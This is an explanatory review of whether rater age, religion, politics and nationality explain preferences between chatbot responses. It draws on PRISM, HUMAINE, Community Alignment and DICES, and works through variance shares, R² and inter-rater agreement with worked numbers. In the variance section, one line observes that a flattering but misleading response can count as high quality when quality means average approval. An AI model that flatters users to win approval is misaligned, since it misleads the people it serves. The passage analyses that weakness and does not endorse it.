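# How Much Rater Demographics Explain of Preference Judgments About Chatbot Responses

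## Chat preference judgments and the datasets that record who made them

A preference judgment is a person's rating of a chatbot response, or their choice between two or more responses to the same prompt. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these judgments because no formula can predict which of two polite, correct responses people would prefer to read. The person making the judgment, called the rater, may be a paid crowdworker, a survey respondent or an ordinary user.

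Raters sometimes disagree, and their disagreements may follow differences in age, nationality, religion or politics. Measuring how much they do requires data that link each judgment to a rater and include information about that rater. Most public datasets lack both the link and the information.

### Scores and choices

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user types "I'm struggling with a loss" and a rater must choose between two replies, called candidate responses. One wishes the user strength from the love and support of their faith. The other leaves religion out and reminds the user that healing takes time.

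A researcher can ask a rater to score each reply or simply to choose the better one. A rater who would score the religious reply 80 out of 100 and the secular one 65 would choose the religious reply. The scores contain more information because they show the 15-point gap as well as which reply the rater prefers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected scores partly for this reason. They also acknowledge that scores are noisier, because scoring a paragraph is harder than picking a favourite, and that the same score means different things to different people.

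Raters can give different scores and still agree about which reply is better. A stern rater might score two replies 45 and 30, while a more generous rater scores both higher but prefers the same one. If raters in one country score every reply ten points higher than raters in another, nationality will help predict scores but not choices. A claim that some trait matters for preference judgments therefore means little unless we know whether the researchers collected scores or choices.

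Both kinds differ from a stated preference, which is what a person says they want from a chatbot without a response to judge. For example, someone may ask for brevity in a questionnaire but then pick the longer answer every time.

### What developers do with the judgments

Developers use preference judgments to train a reward model, which is a model that predicts which response people prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training pushes the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one, and in the usual set-up the gap has a definite meaning. If the two replies get rewards r_A and r_B, then

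P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When 70 out of 100 raters pick the religious reply, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' rewards is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with higher reward. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the same human choices.

That formula has no term for the rater. The 30 people who preferred the secular reply only make the gap slightly smaller. The reward model and the chatbot would be the same whether those 30 people were all atheists or had nothing in common.

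Leaderboards apply the same arithmetic to whole chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user talks to two chatbots without knowing which they are and votes for one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for paired contests, turns these votes into one strength score per chatbot. If chatbot X wins three votes in four against Y, and Y wins two in three against Z, their strengths are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1. The model then predicts that X would beat Z six times in seven, even if no user has compared them. Here too, the result is a single ranking for everyone, so if older and younger users would rank the chatbots differently, the published ranking depends on how many of each voted.

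### Where a 70–30 split can come from

The 70 and the 30 could have arisen in several ways, and in practice the causes mix.

Part of any judgment reflects aspects of response quality that nearly everyone agrees on. If the secular reply had broken off mid-sentence or plainly misunderstood the user's situation, the vote might have been 98 to 2, regardless of the raters' religion.

Preferences may also differ between groups. For example, most believers may have chosen the religious reply and most non-believers the other. Researchers can see this only through demographic labels, which record a rater's membership in a group, such as an age band, gender, country, religion or party. These labels are proxies, and Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) say in *DICES Dataset* that they use demographics to stand in for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. The label "Christian" predicts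 a choice between condolences only to the extent that raters with that label share something that affects the choice.

Individual taste is the stable part of a person's preferences that demographic labels don't explain. For example, an atheist may prefer a religious reply because it sounds like her grandmother. Her survey answers wouldn't have predicted that choice, but she would make it again next week.

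The last source of variation is noise. A rater may skim the second reply, or find the two equally good and click on the left one, and might choose differently the next day. Noise is hard to tell apart from real disagreement, and Aroyo and colleagues list this problem among the work their project has left to do. A split vote can come from sincerely held beliefs, but also from careless raters, a badly designed task or an unclear item.

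How much variation counts as group difference rather than individual taste depends on what the questionnaire asked. If nobody asked the 100 raters about religion, the believers' shared liking for the first reply is counted as many separate individual tastes. Any estimate of how much "demographics" explain therefore applies only to the labels the researchers recorded, in the categories they used.

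Statisticians estimate the size of each of these parts by dividing up the variance of the judgments, and each part requires different data. Measuring group differences requires demographic labels for the raters. Measuring individual taste requires many judgments from each person, linked by an identifier. To measure agreement on quality, several people have to judge the same responses, and to measure noise directly, one person has to judge the same responses twice.

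### What most public datasets lack

The "helpful and harmless" comparisons that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022 are a widely known public collection, but they fail nearly all of these demands. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the set holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, with one rater per prompt, and it does not separate one rater's judgments from another's. Bai and colleagues did ask about their raters' backgrounds, and Kirk and colleagues reproduce the answers for the 28 people who supplied more than 80% of the feedback. All of them lived in the United States, and about two thirds were white. Because these answers are not linked to individual comparisons, they cannot show whether the white raters chose differently from the others.

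Chatbot Arena voters do not give their ages, so nobody can compare the votes of over-55s with those of under-35s. The votes have the strength of coming from real users with their own questions, but Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, object that these users select themselves and stay anonymous. Kirk and colleagues add that the users come from a narrow community and that their prompts lean towards coding and other set tasks.

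Because human feedback is expensive, researchers have also built preference datasets without raters in the ordinary sense, by scraping preferences from Reddit and Stack Overflow or using language models in place of people.

OpenAssistant Conversations, a volunteer project from 2023, is a partial exception. It asked contributors for their demographics, but answering was optional. Zhang and colleagues count it among the datasets with unrepresentative raters.

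### Four datasets that recorded backgrounds

Four datasets record who made the judgments. PRISM comes from Kirk and colleagues, a group led from Oxford. HUMAINE comes from Petrova and colleagues at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Community Alignment comes from Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta. DICES, by Aroyo and colleagues, is largely a Google project and consists of two sets of conversations, each with its own pool of raters.

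| Dataset | Year | Raters | Countries | Main labels | Politics | Religion | Kind of judgment | Several raters on the same item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2024 | 1,500 | 38 by residence, 75 by birth | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, country | No | Yes | Score from 1 to 100 for each of up to four responses | Not by design: raters wrote their own prompts |
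| HUMAINE | 2026 | 23,404 | US, UK | Age, ethnicity, politics, country | Yes | Not among the sampling groups | Choice between two chatbots, ties allowed, on five questions | No: raters chose their own topics |
| Community Alignment | 2026 | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Age, gender, ethnicity, country | Not among the balancing labels | Not among the balancing labels | Choice of one response from four | Yes, for 2,582 prompts with at least 10 raters each |
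| DICES | 2023 | 173 and 123 | US and India; US only | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, country | No | No | "Yes", "no" or "unsure" on a list of safety questions | Yes: 60–70 raters per conversation in one set, all 123 in the other |

Of PRISM's 1,500 raters, 1,396 judged chatbot responses. The other 104 filled in the survey but never talked to a chatbot. The DICES team excluded 13 raters from the larger pool and 19 from the smaller one for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In Community Alignment, the subsets that balance age, gender and ethnicity cover 2,215 of the 3,603 raters. The paper also describes a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, which used its own prompts and responses.

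Politics and religion are the most unevenly recorded labels, though many people would expect them to matter most. HUMAINE records party, sorting its American raters into Democrats, Republicans and Independents and its British raters among five parties. PRISM records religion. Kirk and colleagues let people describe their faith in their own words, got 137 different descriptions, and sorted these into broader groups. Some of the sorting took judgment, since a person can belong to a religion culturally without believing in it. PRISM's background questions don't cover politics, so nobody can use it to check whether a religious difference is really a political one. HUMAINE did not recruit by religion, so checking whether a political difference is really a religious one is just as hard there.

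The "political affiliation" field in DICES records whether the rater thought the chatbot took sides on, or played down, a controversial topic. It does not record the rater's own party. The rater survey asks about gender, sexual orientation, race, age, education, native language and disability, but not about political party or religion.

The last column of the table matters most for what each dataset can show. When raters write their own prompts, a difference between groups may come from what they asked rather than what they liked. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly. Men would then rate GPT-4 lower, and the sexes would seem to disagree about the chatbot even though no man and woman had disagreed about any one response. Researchers can correct for topic afterwards, but only roughly. Community Alignment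 avoids the problem for prompts that ten or more people judged. DICES avoids it best, because every rater in its smaller set judged all 350 conversations.

DICES is limited by its subject matter. Its raters read conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something bad, and they marked whether its last reply was harmful, biased, misleading and so on. They never chose between responses. Rating a response is a preference judgment in the broad sense, but a person can find a reply safe and still not want it. People from different backgrounds might also disagree about what counts as offensive but hardly at all about which recipe reads better. The DICES findings on demographic labels are therefore mainly evidence about safety judgments, and applying them to everyday chat requires further argument.

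Recruitment also limits what the labels can mean. PRISM and HUMAINE both recruited raters through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour, and PRISM took only people who had passed a screen for fluent English, including the 65 who lived in Chile. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such people are necessarily comfortable online. A Chilean or a pensioner who does paid studies in English on a laptop may have more in common with the other raters than most Chileans or pensioners would. If so, differences between groups in these data would be smaller than the differences between the populations the labels refer to, though nobody can tell by how much from the raters alone.

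## How the variance of a judgment is divided and measured

To measure the influence of demographic labels, statisticians write each judgment as a sum, with one term for every cause they want to tell apart. They then estimate how much each term varies. The sum is easiest to write for scores:

score = overall average + response quality + group effect + rater effect + group-by-response interaction + rater-by-response interaction + noise

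Suppose a Christian rater gives 74 out of 100 to the reply that wishes a grieving user strength from their faith. With invented numbers, her score might break down like this:

| Term | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | The mean of all raters' scores for all responses | 60 |
| Response quality | How far this response's average lies from the overall average | +5 |
| Group effect | How much higher or lower Christians score than everyone else on average, whatever the response | +2 |
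| Rater effect | How much higher or lower this rater scores than other Christians, whatever the response | −6 |
| Group-by-response interaction | How much more Christians like this response than the terms above predict | +8 |
| Rater-by-response interaction | How much more this rater likes it than other Christians do, allowing for her strictness: her individual taste | +4 |
| Noise | The part that would change if she scored the same reply again | +1 |

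"Response quality" in this model means only average approval. If most raters enjoy flattery, a flattering response counts as high quality even if it misleads the user.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model of how people label data. In it, a label depends on an interpretation that everyone shares, the labeller's own stable interpretation, the item's ambiguity, the labeller's general tendencies, and temporary causes such as tiredness. The model has no terms for groups. If demographic labels are added, part of the labeller's general tendencies becomes a group effect, and part of the labeller's own interpretation becomes a group-by-response interaction.

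The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the overall average. When the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores, so their shares sum to 100%.

### R² and the intraclass correlation

Researchers usually estimate these shares with a mixed model, which handles two kinds of predictor differently. Demographic labels normally enter as fixed effects, with a coefficient for each category. Individual raters and responses enter as random effects, meaning that the model mainly estimates how widely they spread. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, define two versions of R² for such models:

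marginal R² = V_fixed / (V_fixed + V_random + V_residual)

conditional R² = (V_fixed + V_random) / (V_fixed + V_random + V_residual)

Here V stands for variance, and the residual is the variance the model doesn't explain. If demographic labels are the only fixed effects, marginal R² is the share of variance that demographics explain. Conditional R² also includes the variance explained by which rater judged which response. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that lies between clusters, such as raters, and is usually calculated as V_random / (V_random + V_residual). Some researchers also include the fixed-effect variance in the denominator, which makes the ICC slightly smaller.

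Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, measured how far each person's rating of a text's offensiveness or politeness was from a language model's rating of the same text. Age, gender, race, occupation and education together gave a marginal R² between 0.012 and 0.016. The conditional R² was between 0.305 and 0.321, and the ICC was 0.3.

The 30% in this ICC combines the variance from differences between texts and between people. For the offensiveness ratings compared with GPT-4o, the standard deviations that Schäfer and colleagues report imply that about 24% of the variance came from differences between texts. Differences between raters accounted for another 6% to 7%, not counting the 1.4% that the labels explained. All these figures describe how far people's ratings were from a language model's, so they can't be used as shares of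 the variance in the ratings themselves.

The definition of the outcome can change whether items or people account for more of the variance. Chew and colleagues applied their model to 500 pairs of sentences that four people labelled and then reviewed two months later. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, errors varied far more between items (variance 0.55) than between people (0.09). When they instead counted labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, the variance between people was 1.41 and the variance between items was close to zero.

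How the researcher enters the demographic labels in the model also affects what a marginal R² measures. A regression of scores on age and gender alone captures only the group effect, such as older raters giving higher scores to everything. To capture the group-by-response interaction, the researcher has to let the differences between groups vary by response, or at least by kind of response.

*partR2* (2021), a paper on dividing R² among predictors, describes a further problem caused by correlated labels. Two related predictors can each explain a lot on their own but very little once the other is in the model. Age and retirement would be an example. A researcher could correctly report either how much age explains alone or how much it adds once retirement is known.

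### What drops out when raters choose

Suppose one rater scores two responses 80 and 70, and another scores them 50 and 40. The four scores average 60. The raters' averages are 75 and 45, each 15 points from 60, so the variance between raters is 15² = 225. Each rater's scores lie 5 points from that rater's average, so the variance within raters is 5² = 25. Rater identity therefore explains 225 of the total 250, or 90% of the variance in scores. But it explains nothing about which response the raters would choose, because both would choose the first.

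Subtracting one score from the other gives the general result. When a rater compares responses A and B, the overall average, the group effect and the rater effect are the same on both sides and cancel:

score A − score B = difference in quality + difference in group-by-response interaction + difference in individual taste + difference in noise

A demographic label can change a choice only through the group-by-response interaction.

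The Bradley–Terry model builds this cancellation in. It gives each option a positive strength p and sets

P(X beats Y) = p_X / (p_X + p_Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y)), where s = ln p.

The probability depends only on the difference between s_X and s_Y, so it doesn't change if a generous rater adds the same amount to every s. The basic model has only one strength per option, so researchers who want to detect disagreement between groups have to let the strengths vary by group. Petrova and colleagues do this with adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics.

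A rater who scores everything high might use the scale loosely or might like chatbots more, so rater effects aren't necessarily meaningless. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (2024) deals with the same ambiguity in ratings of voices by counting only the interaction between person and voice as personal taste and leaving out the general level of a person's ratings. That seems the right choice for studying which response people prefer.

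### Telling taste from noise

Suppose the other terms of the model predict that a rater will score a reply 70, and she scores it 80. The extra 10 points could be taste or noise. If she judges each response only once, more data from other raters cannot separate the two. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) shows that the same disagreement between people fits both a model in which everyone is trying to give the same answer but makes errors and a model in which everyone reports a valid view of their own.

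A second judgment of the same reply helps. If she gives it 79 the next time, the surplus looks like taste, and if she gives it 69, it looks like noise. Over many responses, researchers can correlate each rater's first scores with their second scores, and also correlate different raters' scores with one another. Correlations ignore whether someone scores high or low overall, so rater effects drop out here too. If raters are about equally noisy, then roughly

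agreement with oneself = (V_quality + V_interactions) / (V_quality + V_interactions + V_noise)

agreement between raters = V_quality / (V_quality + V_interactions + V_noise)

and the difference between the two correlations is the share that belongs to stable preferences that people don't hold in common.

In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018), people rated unfamiliar faces twice. For gender, each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79, so almost all the stable variance was shared among raters. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. By the formulas, about 37% of the variance in dominance ratings was shared, 25% was stable but personal, and 38% was noise.

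If an average rater's stable departures from the consensus make up 25% of the variance, that share would include any group-by-response interaction, because the calculation uses no demographic labels. Repeated judgments therefore give an upper limit on what demographics can explain, in this case 25% of the variance, however detailed the labels.

Researchers without repeated judgments can check whether a rater's earlier choices help predict her later ones on different responses. Suppose she has picked the shorter answer nine times out of ten, while other raters picked it half the time. If she keeps picking shorter answers, the pattern can't be noise, since noise in past choices doesn't predict future ones. This method tends to understate taste, because it counts any preference the prediction misses as noise. Repeated judgments can overstate taste, because a rater may remember her earlier answer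 and repeat it to be consistent, or a bad mood may affect both judgments if she makes them in the same sitting.

### How a gap between groups becomes a share of variance

Suppose two equal-sized groups choose between responses A and B, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other choose A. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variance, even though the groups have opposite majorities.

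This figure is low because 40% of each group sides with the other group's majority. Someone who guessed each rater's choice from their group would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

When two groups of raters are equal in size and overall preference is split evenly between responses A and B, the share of variance explained by group (R²) is the square of the gap between the groups' rates of preferring A. A 10-point gap explains 1% of the variance, and a 50-point gap explains 25%. Even if 90% of one group and 10% of the other prefer A, 36% of the variance remains unexplained. The share also falls when one group is small. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer A, the 20-point gap explains 4% when the groups are equal in size, but about 1.5% when the group at 60% makes up only a tenth of the raters. For scores, R² depends on both the gap between group averages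 and the spread of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, two equal groups whose averages differ by 10 points give an R² of 4%.

Because R² is a ratio, it also changes when the other sources of variance change. In the experiments in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, the shared part of the variance grew when people answered yes or no instead of using a multi-point scale, and when the faces were more diverse. Shares from a dataset of scores and a dataset of choices are therefore not directly comparable, even if the raters have identical preferences.

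A binary choice doesn't show how strong the rater's preference is. Many analyses therefore assume an unobserved continuous preference, called the latent scale, and that the rater picks A whenever it is above zero. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* (2018) calls the calculation of R² in such models contentious, partly because the size of the residual variance is unclear. Logistic regression fixes the residual variance on the latent scale at π²/3, or about 3.29. In the 60–40 example, the group means on this scale are plus and minus ln(60/40) = 0.405, which gives a between-group variance of 0.164. The latent R² is then 0.164 / (0.164 + 3.29), or 4.8%, compared with 4% for the choices themselves.

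The two figures can be much further apart when nearly everyone agrees. If 97% of one group and 93% of the other choose A because B is plainly worse, group membership explains 0.8% of the variance in actual choices but 5.7% on the latent scale. Few choices differ between the groups, but the estimated difference in strength of preference is sizeable. Nakagawa and colleagues approximate the R² for actual choices by replacing π²/3 with 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion choosing A. That value is 4 for an even split and about 21 when 95% agree. The figure for actual choices is the relevant one for someone who wants to know how many choices would change, and papers that report R² for choices should say which scale they used.

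### Why 4% can still matter for an average

Suppose a company hires 1,000 raters, all from the group in which 60% prefer A, while its users come equally from both groups. About 60% of the raters will prefer A, compared with 50% of the users, so using only that group creates an error of 10 points. The standard error, which is the typical error from drawing a random sample of 1,000 people from that group, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points.

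Hiring 100,000 such raters would cut the standard error to about 0.15 points but would not change the 10-point error. A random sample of 25 users has a standard error of 10 points, so the company's 1,000 raters are no better a guide to its users than those 25 would typically be.

In a large pool, individual tastes average out because some raters lean towards A for private reasons and others towards B, but a group difference remains if every rater belongs to the same group. A demographic difference can therefore be nearly useless for predicting one person's choice and still badly distort the pool's average. Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to simulate pools restricted to one group.

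If the pool contains people from both groups, weighting can fix the problem. With 800 raters from one group and 200 from the other, the raw figure would be 56%. Giving each group half the weight brings it back to 50%, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. Weighting is impossible if the dataset doesn't record each rater's group.

Differences in taste average out only if taste doesn't affect who joins the pool. People who love terse answers with lots of code may be especially likely to vote on a public chatbot leaderboard. If so, their taste would distort the average as a missing group does, and there would be no label to correct it with.

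The 10-point error matters more when the comparison is close. In the example, users are evenly split, but the raters' votes would give A a reward 0.41 higher than B, and training would push the chatbot towards A. If the groups had preferred A at 90% and 70%, the rater pool would still be off by 10 points, but most users and most raters would prefer A. A label that explains 4% of the variance in choices is also of little use to a developer who wants to adapt a chatbot to each user, because it would often lead to the wrong response.

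### Common misreadings

A p-value depends on the number of judgments as well as the size of the effect, though people often treat a small p-value as evidence of a large effect. For two groups, the standard test statistic is roughly the number of independent judgments multiplied by R², and a result passes the usual 5% threshold when that product exceeds 3.84. With 23,404 independent choices, one for each HUMAINE rater, a label would pass if it explained 0.02% of the variance, which is a gap of about 1.4 points between groups of equal size. A large p-value likewise doesn't show that an effect is small. With 20 raters in each group, the 60–40 split would fail the test, although the groups have opposite majorities. If each rater supplies many judgments, an analysis that treats them all as independent produces p-values that are too small.

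In Schäfer and colleagues' data, Black or African American annotators' ratings of offensiveness on a five-point scale were 0.22 points further from GPT-4o's than white annotators' ratings were (p < 0.001). Black or African American annotators supplied 559 of the 4,500 ratings. A gap of that size between them and everyone else would explain roughly 0.6% of the variance in the distances. The p-value does not show how small this share is, though such a gap may still be worth correcting if it consistently disadvantages one group.

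Rank shifts are also easy to misread. Petrova and colleagues report that a chatbot's rank within an age group differs from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, out of 28 chatbots. This figure can't be converted into a share of variance without knowing how far apart the chatbots' scores are. Suppose ten chatbots win between 49% and 51% of their comparisons. A two-point change in one group could move a chatbot from last place to first among the ten, but a two-point gap between groups would explain about 0.04% of the variance in choices. Petrova and colleagues describe many of the lower-ranked chatbots as statistically indistinguishable. Random error also inflates the average shift. Each group's ranking uses fewer comparisons than the overall one, and because the measure averages absolute differences, errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

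A third mistake is to confuse a share of one part of the variance with a share of the total. Suppose a researcher computes the percentage of raters who prefer A in each of 20 countries and finds that average religiosity explains 80% of the differences between countries. If countries account for only 2% of the variance in individual choices, country-level religiosity explains only 1.6% of that variance. Similarly, age could be by far the strongest of three demographic labels and still explain very little of the total variance.

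The mistake is easy to make with taste as well. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024) attributes 59% to 75% of the variance in people's liking for voices to private taste, depending on the style of singing or speech. Those percentages exclude noise and rater effects. People's ratings of the same recordings correlated at 0.49 from one occasion to the next, so about half of the variation within a person's ratings was noise. With that noise included, private taste accounts for roughly 29% to 37% of the variation within a person's ratings.

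## How far people agree on accuracy and clarity

If nearly everyone agreed on which of two responses is more accurate and clearer, rater demographics could affect only choices based on other qualities. Nearly everyone says that accuracy matters, but two people who both want it may still pick different responses from the same pair, and both may fail to notice that the response they picked is wrong.

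### What people say they want

Before PRISM's participants talked to a chatbot, Kirk and colleagues asked how strongly they agreed that a language model should, for example, produce factual and informative responses. Participants answered with a slider scored from 0 to 100, without seeing the score. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness received average importance scores of 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The variance in scores was about three times as large for values as for factuality.

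It was easy to agree that facts matter, since participants did not have to give up brevity or warmth when setting the sliders. The scores also predicted people's later judgments poorly. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite response had done on the same attributes and how much each attribute had influenced their choice. Those two sets of ratings mostly correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with the survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. The narrow spread of the scores probably contributes too, because if almost everyone puts factuality near 90, the score can't separate people who will pick the accurate reply from people who won't.

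The same participants also wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary model how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed all 1,500 answers. A human coder read each one and marked about fifty values as wanted, opposed, mixed or not mentioned. Truthfulness was the most commonly wanted value; 49% of participants asked for it and nobody opposed it. No other value was wanted by as many as a quarter of participants. Warmth and support were wanted by 23%, usefulness and politeness by 22% each, and safety by 21%. Responses that were easy to understand were wanted by 19%, and one person wanted the opposite.

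The slider scores show that the other 51% cared about truth too. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may leave out what they take for granted. The 49% is better read as the share of people who were thinking about truth when they answered. The lack of opposition isn't very informative either, because hardly anyone would ask a chatbot to be wrong. People did oppose other things. Of the 229 who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% didn't. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% against.

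People also meant different things by truth. Most only used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted the chatbot to collect every side's view and let them decide, while others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group trusted procedures such as peer review. Some wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect, and many asked the model to admit when it doesn't know. All of them would reject a wrong date for the moon landing, but on a disputed question about immigration, someone who wants expert consensus and someone who wants unpopular facts might each call the other's preferred reply inaccurate.

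The percentages above are approximate because coding the answers involved judgment. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement averaged 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement between a language model's coding and the human coding was similar, at 0.51 across all the answers. But the main coder had already seen the model's results when she did her full pass, so the agreement between the two humans is the better check.

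### Who asks for truth and who asks for warmth

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also tested whether background predicts these requests, using linear regressions on the ten most requested values, the two most contested and the most disliked. They first merged demographic categories that made little difference. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for warmth and support (p < 0.001) and about 6 points less likely to ask for politeness. People with a graduate or professional degree were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 12 points more likely to ask for careful weighing of evidence. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. Participants from Germanic Europe were more likely to ask for careful weighing of evidence, by 21 points in the paper's text and 24 in its appendix, which differ slightly in a few places.

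The paper gives no R² for these models, but the gaps allow a rough estimate. With equal numbers of men and women, the variance between groups is (0.125 / 2)², or 0.0039. Since 23% of people asked for warmth, the total variance is 0.23 × 0.77, or 0.177. Gender therefore explains about 2% of the variation in who asks for warmth. The Latin American gap in truthfulness would explain 1.8% if half the sample were Latin American, and less otherwise. The gap for Germanic Europe is larger, but it would explain about 1.5% if a twentieth of the sample came from that region.

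The gender gap in warmth is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the smaller gaps may be. With thirteen values and dozens of demographic categories, some differences could pass the 5% threshold by chance, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present the regressions as a source of hypotheses. They also report that their two coders understood some codes, including warmth, differently, so another coder might have found a larger or smaller gap. A man who doesn't think to ask for warmth may still choose the warmer reply when he sees it.

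### Agreement on the same pair

When several raters judge the same two responses, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two of them pick the same one. Many papers report kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

When raters choose between two responses and each side wins about half the time, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, kappa is 0.5. In this balanced case, kappa also equals the correlation between two raters' choices, so it estimates the share of the variance in choices that comes from response quality.

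Kappa can mislead when almost all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But because one of them accepted everything, chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of disagreement about chatbot responses. It uses the individual judgments behind two existing datasets whose prompts came mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the study treated the difference between a rater's two scores as their preference. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting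 pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

These percentages count response pairs with any dissent, which makes disagreement look more common than it is between two raters. Suppose each of four raters had a 12% chance of picking the less popular response. About 40% of response pairs would then have at least one dissenter, although any two raters would agree 79% of the time. Actual agreement in these datasets was weaker than in that example. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. That measure also takes account of ties and differences in strength of preference, which probably explains part of the gap.

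### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely reasons for disagreement. A pair could have several.

| Likely reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
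| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Refusals were another common reason in MultiPref, which includes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but a rare one in HelpSteer2.

Most of these reasons concern clarity. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Someone who wants a clear answer could reasonably choose either. The same is true of two explanations of Schrödinger's cat written at different levels. People can agree almost completely that clarity matters and still disagree about which response is clearer, because clarity depends on what the reader already knows and how much they want to read.

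Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and should not be treated as noise, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. They inferred the reasons for disagreement from the responses, and when three of them classified the same pairs, they agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). More importantly, a visible difference between two responses may not be what divided the raters. If one response is much longer and the raters care so little that they choose almost at random, the pair will still look like a disagreement about length.

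The classification shows that factual errors contribute to a minority of disputed pairs, only about a quarter even in HelpSteer2. A pair in which every rater missed the same error would not appear among the disputes, so this doesn't mean raters agree about errors whenever they occur.

### Agreement rates in 2026

Recent studies of specialised tasks report raw agreement between 70% and 80%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of machine-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, reports 79.5% agreement between people.

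Neither figure is close to unanimity. If 83% of people prefer one report and 17% the other, two people chosen at random will agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). The experts agreed about as often as a typical split of 83 to 17 would produce, and the figure for emotional support corresponds to a split of about 88 to 12. By the balanced-case rule, about 43% of the variance in the experts' choices was shared. The other 57% covers group differences, individual taste and noise.

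Agreement was only somewhat higher where readers could check the facts. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, compared with 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Even on legal questions, experts who read the same two reports often disagreed about which was better. One report may be more accurate while the other is more complete or easier to follow.

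People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses that used a chatbot's memory of the user in different ways, and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by ten points. Still, if noise of this size is common, two raters who agree 71% of the time may be near the maximum possible, and much of their disagreement would not reflect either person's tastes or background.

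### When the models are closely matched

Chatbots have improved a great deal since the early preference datasets were collected. If the worst responses have disappeared, raters have fewer obvious faults to spot, so they should agree less often.

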